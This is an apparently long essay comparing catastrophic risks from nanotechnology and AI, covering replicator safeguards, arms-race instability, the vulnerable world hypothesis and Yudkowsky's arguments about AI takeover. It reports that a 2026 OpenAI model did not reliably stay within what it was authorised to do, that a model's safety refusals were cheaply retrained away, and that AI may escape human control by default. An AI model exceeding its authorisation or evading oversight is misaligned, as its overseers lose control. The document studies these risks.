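The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology broke the problem into parts. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes its list of the capabilities that a grey goo machine would need to combine in one small package:

- **Mobility:** it has to travel through the environment.
- **Shell:** it needs a thin barrier against ultraviolet light and stray chemicals.
- **Control:** it has to carry a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them.
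- **Metabolism:** it must break down whatever it finds into simple feedstock.
- **Fabrication:** it must turn the feedstock into working parts.

A nanofactory must be able to fabricate, but its owner can control it from an ordinary computer and buy the feedstock ready-made, and its casing can protect the machinery inside. A fabricator that falls out of the factory does nothing, because it lacks control, feedstock and protection.

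Leaving capabilities out is inherently safe design, as with dynamite. It is more dependable than a guard, which can fail while the hazard remains. For example, a careless technician could let a free-living replicator out of a locked laboratory, but the same mistake would make no difference if the machine had no metabolism. Freitas and Merkle recommend restricting several abilities at once, including movement, diet, control over copying and the capacity to change. If a machine then unexpectedly gained one ability, such as using a common chemical as food, that alone would not set it free.

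Phoenix and Treder (2003) wrote in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* that a controlled nanofactory "would pose no inherent danger". This seems right for runaway copying, but it is too sweeping for the machine as a whole, since their abstract also mentions scenarios in which people use tiny manufacturing systems to make destructive products.

### Instructions from outside

Some researchers wanted to keep small replicators as a manufacturing method but make them safe. Ralph Merkle proposed the broadcast architecture, in which the machines carry no blueprint. An outside computer sends each instruction to all of them at once, for instance as pressure pulses through the liquid they float in, and each machine carries it out and waits for the next. A replicator that escapes from the tank stops because it no longer receives instructions.

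Designers can withhold materials in the same way. In what Freitas and Merkle call the vitamin architecture, replicators depend on parts or substances that people must supply, as the body depends on vitamins in food. In another design they describe, the machines multiply in a special chemical bath and stop when the chemicals run out.

In one scheme, a robotic arm on a surface builds a second arm on a facing surface, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling until both surfaces are full. Freitas and Merkle call the system "inherently safe" because the arms need ready-made parts, outside power and a stream of computer signals. The number of arms grows exponentially, but switching off the power stops the growth.

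The Foresight Institute brought these ideas together in its Guidelines for the development of molecular nanotechnology, which grew out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. In the June 2000 version, the institute asks developers never to make artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It recommends making replicators depend on broadcast signals or on fuels and "vitamins" that do not occur in nature, and it discourages designs that can evolve.

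A safe replicator might evolve into a dangerous one, as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. The Guidelines recommend that a machine carrying its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint and the new machine doesn't work. A 128-bit check of this kind would miss a random error about once in 10³⁸ times, while the carbon in the living world is enough to build fewer than 10³³ of Freitas's smallest replicators. Bacteria have no comparable protection. The calculation assumes that the checking mechanism keeps working, which engineers would have to ensure by other means.

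### The designer who leaves the safeguards out

These measures work only if designers choose to include them. A determined designer could put the blueprint back into the machine, enable it to digest raw materials and leave out the encryption. The Guidelines are voluntary, so they would not restrain such a person.

Freitas and Merkle concede this. They compare nanotechnology with fireworks, drugs and aircraft, which physics allows in both safe and dangerous versions. Anyone can buy a paper aeroplane, while treaties and export controls restrict ballistic missiles. They would likewise ban free-living replicators and apply lighter rules to systems that cannot survive outdoors. Freitas had already called in 2000 for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with foraging replicators made of non-living hardware, though he wanted computer simulations to continue.

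They oppose a ban on the whole field because they think it would fail, and would mostly hold back the responsible groups that might develop defences. In support, they quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds on a British act of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Reynolds suggests that this is why German missiles later fell on London, rather than British missiles on Germany. The example is weak because the German missiles came from a military programme that began more than half a century after the act, and the British government remained free to run its own.

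Freitas and Merkle expect society to respond to accidents as it does to fires, with increasingly large measures, from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of aircraft over a burning forest. Runaway replicators would resemble fire in that they spread by consuming what they touch, but firefighters have had countless small fires to learn from. If Phoenix and Drexler are right that free-living replicators have no ordinary use, there might be no smaller outbreaks to learn from before the first serious one.

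### What Drexler took back

Drexler retracted much less than newspapers suggested when they reported on the 2004 paper. The *Sydney Morning Herald* wrote that he now saw nothing to fear from nanotechnology, but also that he feared its use in weapons. He still held that runaway copying was physically possible, and that it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology in 1986 without the risks. However, he called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction" because he thought nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need.

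Drexler (2008), in *No gooey nonsense*, a short comment on a journal article, went further. He called the grey goo scenarios popular fantasies that had grown out of a few quite different statements in his first book. This is hard to accept, because the book describes omnivorous artificial bacteria that destroy the biosphere in days, and Drexler himself wrote in 2004 that he had deliberately sketched a worst case. More convincingly, he added that designs from 1992 onwards contain nothing like a "nanobug".

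Under the benign-user test, the retraction establishes only that runaway copying is not an intrinsic danger of the nanofactory. If careful and well-meaning people ran nanofactories all over the world, some machines would break and some operators would make mistakes, but no machine would start using grass to copy itself.

Suppose that equally careful and well-meaning people build free-living replicators, perhaps to clean up oil spills. To do this, the machines would need to move, feed themselves and multiply at sea. If their makers misjudged what else they could digest, they might spread far beyond the spill. The danger would be intrinsic to this design, and the remedy would be to build something else. Drexler and Phoenix showed that nanotechnology can do without the dangerous design, but they neither showed nor claimed that the design is safe.

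This is less reassuring if someone would want such a machine. Phoenix and Drexler saw no incentive to build one, but there is already some demand for things that spread and feed by themselves. Freitas mentions field tests in which companies injected bacteria into the ground to digest pollution. He also thought that the highest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that feed on one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or the tar that binds asphalt. He estimated that the world's roads contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of asphalt. The binder is a petroleum product, so a machine built to digest spilled oil might also be able to digest the binder in roads.

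The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology therefore went too far when it wrote that developing and using molecular manufacturing carried "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo. Freitas was more careful in 2000. He thought machines able to consume the living world were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, but he allowed that they might emerge from deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps with programs that imitate evolution. A researcher running such an experiment could intend no harm. The Center's warning about hobbyists, by contrast, describes a danger from use, because people who release replicators for fun, as some release computer viruses, are behaving recklessly.

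### Does grey goo need intelligence?

In online debates since at least 2012, some people interested in AI risk have argued that grey goo is really an AI problem, not a nanotechnology problem. They reason that if bad programming causes it, the fault lies in the computer that controls the machines. The usual reply is that a machine can copy itself without being intelligent in any interesting sense. A replicator's program might be no more sophisticated than a washing machine's, which hardly anyone worried about AGI considers a threat.

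A more developed version of the argument holds that grey goo could not threaten humanity's survival without AI. A replicator in varied surroundings would have to find, identify and process materials, assemble the parts and decide where to go next, all while people tried to destroy it. Supporters think only an intelligent machine could overcome these obstacles. Simple replicators might evolve intelligence through mutation and natural selection, but they would then have developed aims their designers never intended, and whatever keeps AI systems under control should work on them too.

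They illustrate the danger of mutation with a machine programmed to move one kilometre west, build a copy and repeat. If damage to its memory changes "km" to "m", the altered machine leaves a thousand times as many copies along the same route, and its descendants soon outnumber the rest. The example shows how selection could favour an unintended fault, and why designers would want the error checks that the Guidelines recommend.

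The argument overstates what a replicator needs to be dangerous. Grey dust would need only sunlight and a few common gases, so it would not have to search for ores or plan a route. Smallpox has no intelligence, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century despite intelligent efforts to stop it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a short program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged the number that set how often it copied itself onto machines that already had it, and that error was enough to bring thousands of them to a halt.

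Supporters of the AI view usually grant that mindless replicators could cause a catastrophe, and deny only that they could wipe out humanity. This claim is more reasonable, since survivors could shelter and build defences. But they would need time, and by Freitas's figures for grey dust, only hours would pass between the first visible dimming and darkness. Intelligence would make a replicator harder to stop, but research on giving AI systems the right aims would do little about a machine that has no aims and only repeats its instructions.

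### Mirror bacteria

Biologists now face a similar choice about a replicator that nobody has made. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They thought that creating one was at least a decade away. Immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria evolved to deal with ordinary molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade many of these defences and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. A leak from a well-meaning laboratory could be enough. Some of the 38 had themselves hoped to make mirror cells, but the group recommended that nobody make them or fund the work unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe. Scientists and policy specialists held further meetings in 2025, including one in June at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where they discussed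 which earlier steps in the research should also be off limits. The 38 did not want to stop work on mirror-image molecules themselves, because some may make useful drugs. Chemists can synthesise these molecules without a living mirror cell, much as a nanofactory would make its products without a replicator that can survive outdoors.

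## War, arms races and misuse: danger through human use

Even if nobody ever built a replicator that could live outdoors, nanofactories could still make weapons for anyone who ordered them. Drexler saw this as the larger problem as early as 1991, in *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book he wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. The book starts from a few truisms. People can use, misuse or abuse almost any technology, and they can have accidents with it. The more powerful a technology is in good hands, the more harm its abuse is likely to do.

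The three then asked whether fallible people of goodwill could use nanotechnology to make others safer, and answered "a clear yes". They also asked whether the world could keep the peace, and answered "an apprehensive maybe". They worried that a country with a working prototype of a weapon could be mass-producing it within days.

### How fast manufacture could lead to war

Today, a country that wants many more weapons needs money, workers and years of factory time, so its neighbours can usually notice the build-up early. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud argued that nanotechnology would remove most of this warning. He thought that war could follow even if all the machines worked perfectly and no government wanted war.

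Gubrud took two ideas from Cold War strategists. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by building faster than its rival. A crisis is unstable if the side that moves first, for example by seizing territory or attacking, gains a significant advantage in the fighting that follows. He expected nanotechnology to cause both kinds of instability.

The arms race would be unstable because production would keep doubling. Gubrud assumed assemblers that copy themselves in about 15 minutes and could build an arsenal, up to the limits of the available materials and energy, in as little as a day. A country that started one doubling late would have half as many weapons as its rival. The slower nanofactory would create the same problem. GiveWell, citing Drexler, gives 10,000 seconds as the time its capacity takes to double. At that rate, a country that started a day late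 would be more than eight doublings behind, and its rival would have about 400 times as many factories.

The late starter would catch up once its rival ran short of materials or energy. But a country that will soon lose its lead has a reason to attack before then, and a country that expects to fall behind has a reason to start early and in secret.

Crises would be unstable because the two sides' weapons would be so close together. During the Cold War, missile submarines had a calming effect because neither side could find and destroy them all at once. Gubrud expected swarms of small, cheap sensors to find them. Rival fleets of small machines would then mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit. As the fleets grew, each machine would be closer to its nearest enemy and could hit it sooner. The larger the build-up, the more an attacker would therefore gain from a surprise strike everywhere at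 once.

Gubrud thought nuclear weapons would still deter an attack for some time. Later, deep shelters, masses of cheap interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs could weaken that deterrence. A country that feared this might build more bombs. The world's stockpiles peaked in the mid-1980s at tens of thousands of warheads, and Gubrud could imagine nanotechnology raising the number into the millions.

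The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology similarly concluded that nuclear programmes need large plants that satellites and inspectors can find, whereas a programme to develop nanotechnological weapons could be small and could test new designs quickly. A country could also place tiny weapons on enemy territory long before using them. Each side would know less about the other's arsenal and have less time to react.

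Gubrud thought that AGI could have the same effects without nanotechnology. Workers and soldiers have always limited the size of wars, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". An automated war machine would have no such limits. A fully automated industry could also, by definition, build more of itself, although much more slowly than assemblers could.

The weakest part of this argument is the timetable. A nanofactory needs purified feedstock and a lot of power, so a country could not produce an army overnight unless it had already built the necessary chemical plants and power stations, and other countries could look for those. Gubrud himself thought that governments could verify a promise not to prepare for mass production if they let each other's monitors in. He wanted them to agree on this in peacetime, because he expected countries to abandon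 a weak agreement as soon as anyone threatened force.

### Would such a war kill everyone?

In an informal survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, participants gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that weapons made by molecular nanotechnology would cause human extinction before 2100. Their median estimate for extinction from a nanotechnology accident was 0.5 per cent.

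Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks from AI, thought the danger from weapons was much smaller than such numbers suggest. In an online discussion around 2012, he said he had read much of the work by the Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and was not very impressed by the risk of extinction. He argued that for a war to kill everyone, the weapons would have to go on killing after both sides had collapsed. Such weapons might be robots numerous enough to hunt down survivors over many years, or replicators that destroyed whatever the survivors lived on. He acknowledged that others disagreed, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ranked nanotechnology second only to AI as a danger.

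The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology estimated that a suitcase could hold 50 billion insect-sized devices, each carrying a lethal dose of poison. That is several for every person alive, but to kill everyone, an attacker would still have to deliver them to every village and submarine on Earth, and would need a reason to do so. Gubrud thought that weapons of genocide would have little military use, because they endanger whoever releases them and do nothing to stop an enemy whose machines fight without people.

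Shulman's doubt therefore seems reasonable, but it applies only to extinction. A war could kill a billion people and still leave many survivors, and the arguments about doubling and surprise would be just as important to such a war.

### A danger that nobody chose

It is hard to say whether the danger of such a war lies in the technology or in its use. It looks like a danger from use, since a general has to order the attack. But the general may be cautious, much prefer peace, and attack only because waiting would leave the country defenceless. Another general in the same position would feel the same pressure. Slower factories in both countries would ease that pressure, even with the same generals in command.

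The danger also depends on relations between countries, because the factories create a reason to strike first only if countries distrust each other and have no common authority to protect them. Britain and France, for example, each have enough nuclear missiles to destroy the other, but neither worries about it. Gubrud, however, thought that even countries without any quarrel were at some risk as long as they kept separate armed forces within reach of each other.

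*Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe on the law and security site Lawfare, proposed a separate category for cases like this, called structural risks. People usually divided the risks of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where somebody uses it for bad ends. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either a faulty system or a guilty user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted policymakers to look further back as well, at how a technology changes the situation in which everyone makes decisions.

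Software that could track every missile submarine might lead to war even if it worked exactly as designed and its owners wanted only to defend themselves. A country that feared losing its submarines in a surprise attack might be tempted to fire first. Competition can also make accidents and misuse more likely, because a company that is afraid of its rivals may spend less time on testing.

The competition between AI companies in 2026 partly fits this description. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the American company Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company can use its rivals as an excuse for what it wanted to do anyway.

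The events of September are better evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, by the news agency ANI (2026), reports that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators and that Sam Altman promised the same for its rival OpenAI. Coordinating the industry's pace, unlike admitting evaluators, requires companies to act together.

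Companies in a race evidently still have some choice, however. The same month, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had given up a planned release after tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Restraint may also have been in the company's interest, since releasing the model might have damaged its reputation.

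### When many people have access

Only a few dozen countries could fight a war of the kind Gubrud described, but Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, worried about a much larger group of potential attackers. Making twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had required rare materials, closely guarded information or large plants. Joy thought that misusing genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require little more than knowledge, which people can copy freely, and he called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The destruction would be worse because these technologies could replicate, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Governments could not confine the work to secret laboratories, because companies were developing the technologies for profit.

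A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that everyone with access to a technology has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, and that they all act independently. If p is this chance and n is the number of people, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of acting maliciously in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten people does so that year is about 0.001 per cent. For a million people, it is about 63 per cent, and over five years it rises above 99 per cent. The risk rises with the number of people, even though no individual has become more malicious.

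This result depends heavily on the assumption that people act independently. If the million people belong to a thousand organisations, and everyone follows their leader's decision, there are only a thousand independent decisions. If each leader also has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing catastrophe, the yearly chance falls to 0.1 per cent. People also imitate one another, so a successful attack might lead to several more in the same year. This would make years without an attack more common and bad years worse.

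The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally dangerous, but a few people probably account for most of the danger. If a thousand of the million accounted for nine-tenths of it, and officials could identify them and deny them access, the yearly chance would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Malice alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. According to a historian he quotes, the police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. In 1993 its members also sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they used a strain meant for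 vaccinating animals, and nobody died. The cult was rich and had trained staff, yet it failed at the practical work, which is evidence against Joy's view that knowledge alone is enough. Nielsen fears that AI will supply the missing competence.

Defences lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. If they stop 99 attempts in 100, the yearly chance for a million people falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, but over a century the risk still adds up to 63 per cent. To make a million people as safe as ten, defences would have to stop all but one attempt in 100,000. Defences may also fail repeatedly, because a method that has worked once can work again until somebody finds a way to stop it.

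### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this kind of worry into a hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, but they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

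To show how much has depended on luck, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered "easy nukes", atom bombs that anyone could make by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Real atom bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody could have been sure of this before doing the physics.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition" (quoted in the online discussion *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*). In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no world authority can reliably stop governments, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing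 so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global output lasting over a decade (from the summary *Civilizational vulnerabilities*).

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want devastation will very probably cause it.
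- **Type 2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors such as states are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so.
- **Type 2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation.
- **Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology carries a hidden risk, and its discoverers cause devastation by accident. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment starts a process that turns the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter.

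Joy feared Type 1, and Gubrud feared something close to Type 2a. Only Type 0 would be dangerous among entirely well-meaning people who took ordinary care. So a world can be vulnerable without technologies that are dangerous in themselves, because ordinary incentives or a few malicious people can be enough.

Bostrom thinks that a general ability to protect such a world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. In the most extreme version he considers, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He leaves open whether this would be desirable. One objection is that whoever ran the system could use it to impose a permanent tyranny, which might itself be a catastrophe. Oppression could also make more people want to destroy civilization.

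Another problem with the urn image is that each ball has a fixed colour. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks that dangerous technologies are likely to turn up, but he points out that how dangerous they are depends on their surroundings. A virus is less dangerous in a vaccinated population, and a missile matters less if somebody has already built an effective shield. If he is right, people can change the colour of some balls by developing defences first. Nielsen adds that a few technologies might be almost impossible to defend against, even if people work on defences first. The hypothesis is also difficult to test because it sets no date, so no number of safe years could refute it.

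### Nielsen on the power of superintelligence

Nielsen thinks that the fundamental danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, is the power it would give to anyone, including a human owner. Most writers who fear superintelligence fear instead that people will lose control of it. Like von Neumann, Nielsen starts by observing that useful and harmful knowledge are hard to separate. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern electronics and much of medicine, but also nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would produce such knowledge much faster. It might find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method by which a small group could kill most of humanity.

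Nielsen doubts that the usual proposed safeguard, in which developers train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, can last. Armies and open-source enthusiasts will want systems without such limits, and people will disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Removing the limits may also be cheap. A group that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model so that it gave much more help with pandemic viruses.

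From this Nielsen concludes that the debate over rebellious machines has misled both sides. People who find a rebellion implausible conclude that there is no danger, although an obedient system could do enormous damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. People who find it plausible often work on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the aims that their makers intend. Nielsen grants that this work reduces some risks, but he thinks it also brings dangerous capabilities closer by making AI easier to sell, while doing little to protect the world from them.

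He thinks the best objection to his argument is that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose. They could control virus-making equipment, use the police and intelligence services, and have superintelligent help of their own. He expects this to work well at first, as it has for thousands of inventions, but to fail if capabilities grow faster than institutions can adapt. Experts can be badly wrong about what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atom bomb would never go off.

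*Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, adds a reason for Nielsen's concern. Large projects have always needed many people's labour, which has held back projects that most people hate. AI would let a handful of people carry out a genocide without persuading anyone else to take part. This resembles Gubrud's point that soldiers and workers get tired and resist. The page also gives objections. AI that speeds up research in general should speed up protective research too, and many other technologies accelerate progress, so AI is not clearly worse. Nobody has measured how large any of these effects would be.

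Nielsen is right that obedience does not make a powerful system safe, but he goes too far in treating control as a side issue. If all the owners of superintelligent systems were careful and kind, obedient systems would do little of the harm he fears, but systems with unintended aims could still do a great deal, so misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Using superintelligence to design vaccines or guard computer networks also requires a system that does what it is asked, so better defences would depend partly on the alignment work he criticises.

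### Giving up, central control and many watchers

Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment. He did not believe that shields would work, and he thought an arms race might be the greatest risk because it would be so hard to stop. The United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons gave him hope. It had realised that such weapons would take great effort to create but would then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. An international ban followed in 1972.

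He wanted inspections of laboratories and computer networks to verify that people had given up the research. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath like the one doctors take, and to report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that checking would be hardest where forbidden work looks like legitimate work, as it often would in these fields.

This plan assumes that people can restrain their curiosity and wish for profit, and that enough of them will risk their careers to expose those who do not. Joy's own example is discouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

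Other critics feared that trying to ban the technology would backfire. Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepted a narrow ban on replicators that can survive in nature but expected broad bans to drive work underground. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit argued in 1991 that a moderately successful ban would push research out of universities into corporate and military laboratories, and that a more successful one would leave it to the most repressive states. These objections are much weaker against a narrow ban, such as the one proposed for mirror bacteria, because researchers would lose little by obeying it.

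Phoenix and Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed in 2003 that nanofactories could be common, so that people would benefit from them, but that a central authority should control what they made. Restricted design software would let owners invent new products while limiting what those products could do. For dangerous experiments, *Unbounding the Future* had already suggested microscopic laboratories sealed inside walls a centimetre thick. To a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, such a wall would be like one several kilometres thick to a person. Researchers would work by remote control, and only information could leave.

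Under this scheme, it matters much less whether ordinary owners are careful or kind, because their machines will not make weapons. Safety depends instead on the people who run the central authority, who would have to stay honest for as long as the system lasted and prevent any government from building an unrestricted nanofactory of its own. The general who wants weapons may also be one of those in charge. A central system would also attract thieves, since one stolen set of codes might unlock every factory.

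Peterson and colleagues begin their paper with James Madison's remark that government would be unnecessary "if men were angels". They distrust rulers at least as much as criminals, for both nanotechnology and AGI. They compare three ways of watching for weapons. Ordinary surveillance by the authorities tends to lead to abuse. Letting citizens watch the authorities too limits abuse but destroys privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing unless it detects something people have agreed in advance to treat as a warning.

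William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, started an early monitoring system of this kind, called Thinthread. It kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found good reason to suspect someone of a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later used a similar system without these protections.

For nanotechnology, Peterson and colleagues would add an "active shield", a network of defensive machines that monitor each other and everyone else. Engineers would design it openly, using computer simulations, before anyone could build it. Many countries would then switch it on simultaneously, so that none had to trust another with the only copy.

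Their plan for AGI is similar. They see civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, in which people, companies and machines with different aims mostly cooperate because each expects to gain. They would spread many AI systems among many owners, so that no single system could dominate, rather than try to build one perfectly benevolent AI, which they compare to searching for a perfect dictator.

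Both plans depend on computers that attackers cannot take over. Peterson and colleagues say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that companies have built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations. Small companies have little reason to change, because attackers prefer bigger targets, and large companies can afford to manage their weaknesses without removing them.

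This approach assumes that most people and institutions will cooperate if coercion is difficult, and that the few who don't will be too weak to overcome the rest, so it doesn't require anyone to be especially good. But giving powerful systems to many owners also increases the number of people in the access calculation, so the defences have to be extremely good. Peterson and colleagues also see a danger in the shield itself. The detailed designs that let every country prepare a defence could let one of them strike first, and each might attack for fear that another would. They write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge."

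## A machine with aims of its own: where AGI is said to differ

A nanofactory makes what its owner orders, so the arguments about war and crime are all about what people would do with it. An AGI might also pursue aims that nobody meant to give it. People now usually cite this as a reason to fear AGI more than nanotechnology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of that view, at first concluded from the same possibility that nanotechnology was the greater danger.

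### A conscience or a will

In 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, wrote to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from ageing, death and other limits. He said that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but that an AI "can have a conscience". Another member, signing as den Otter, replied that an AI would have a will and an intelligence but not necessarily a conscience, which made it a far more formidable weapon. He called nanotechnology "just stupid goo" that people could trick, avoid and destroy, and said that a superintelligence would keep inventing new ways through their defences.

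Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, replied that he was worried about deliberately developed weapons, not goo. He believed that people always use technologies with military potential and that there was hardly any defence against nanotechnological weapons. If so, the greater power of a superintelligence made no practical difference, because a bullet kills a person as surely as a nuclear bomb does.

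Den Otter also expected armed forces to experiment with AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he might not worry enough about "AI abuse", but he guessed that a self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it. With luck, it would spend little time between being too stupid to do much harm and being too clever for anyone to control. He therefore counted the loss of human control as a safeguard, because a general cannot misuse a machine that does not obey him, though this makes sense only if the machine has better aims than the general.

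Later that month, in *Re: Fears of nanotech* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnological weapons were vastly easier to build than shields against them, and that people would very probably use the weapons. He also thought suppressing a technology only adds to the damage. He therefore wanted to steer towards AI, or some other technology with "a built-in conscience", even if nobody could know it would be friendly.

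In January 2001 Yudkowsky argued with John Marlow about which technology was more dangerous. Marlow thought nanotechnology was the biggest risk and AI perhaps a close second, but he wanted nanotechnology for its almost limitless benefits and saw "only certain disaster" in an AI cleverer than people. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Paradox*, answered that AI was "much less risky than nanotechnology". He thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, his term for one with reliably benevolent aims, but he saw no way of developing nanotechnology that "doesn't end in a short war". He argued that attack had been stronger than defence since the invention of the intercontinental missile, and that nanotechnology would widen the gap and remove the conditions that had so far prevented nuclear war.

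He therefore wanted AI to come first. A Friendly AI would help people survive the arrival of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help anyone to make AI friendly. It would supply computers with thousands or millions of times the power of a human brain, and anyone who owned one could then produce an AI by brute force, without understanding it. He put humanity's chance of survival at

P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(its first builders make it friendly).

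At 70 per cent for each factor, the result would be 34 per cent. The formula gives people no chance of survival if nanotechnology comes first. This assumes that a war fought with nanotechnology would kill everyone, and Shulman's doubts about such wars apply here too. The last two factors also allow for an AI that kills everyone. Yudkowsky called AI the smaller risk because he was confident that he could make it friendly.

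### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

He had grown up believing in technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls reading, at age nine, a book in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He came to see scientists and engineers as the good side and those who wanted to restrain them as the bad side. He eventually accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but, as he writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he still believed that any AI people created would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost".

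He dates the end of this belief to late 2002. He had been comparing natural selection with human intelligence, and was also writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any thinking. He explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that this third case helped him see that all three push the future into a small part of the range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. A powerful one could push the future towards any outcome, including ones that nobody would want, and its power would not make it moral.

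He then re-examined an AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, as far as the design made sense, the AI would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. He had missed this for about six years. He decided that a builder could follow the rules of science, be a nice person and run the best project in the world, and still kill everyone. This is close to the benign-user test, which he thought AI failed.

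He also noticed that other researchers answered such worries by saying that a less careful project would overtake them if they slowed down to work on safety. He suspected that they could vividly imagine losing the race but could not vividly imagine killing everyone by their own mistake.

An argument changed Yudkowsky's mind, since there was no AI of the relevant kind to test. He wrote his account six years later and admits he is unsure of the order of events. The essays explain why he changed his mind, but whether he was right depends on the argument.

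Yudkowsky made the argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute. An article on Lawfare quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the intermediate step is that people lose control of the system by default.

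### From aims to power

The argument starts with how developers make AI systems. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into repetitive mathematical structures. A fairly simple procedure then adjusts the weights over several months as it processes trillions of words. Engineers can read the logic of ordinary software line by line, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights this way. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared the process to growing an organism and said that developers were already getting systems that did things nobody had asked for.

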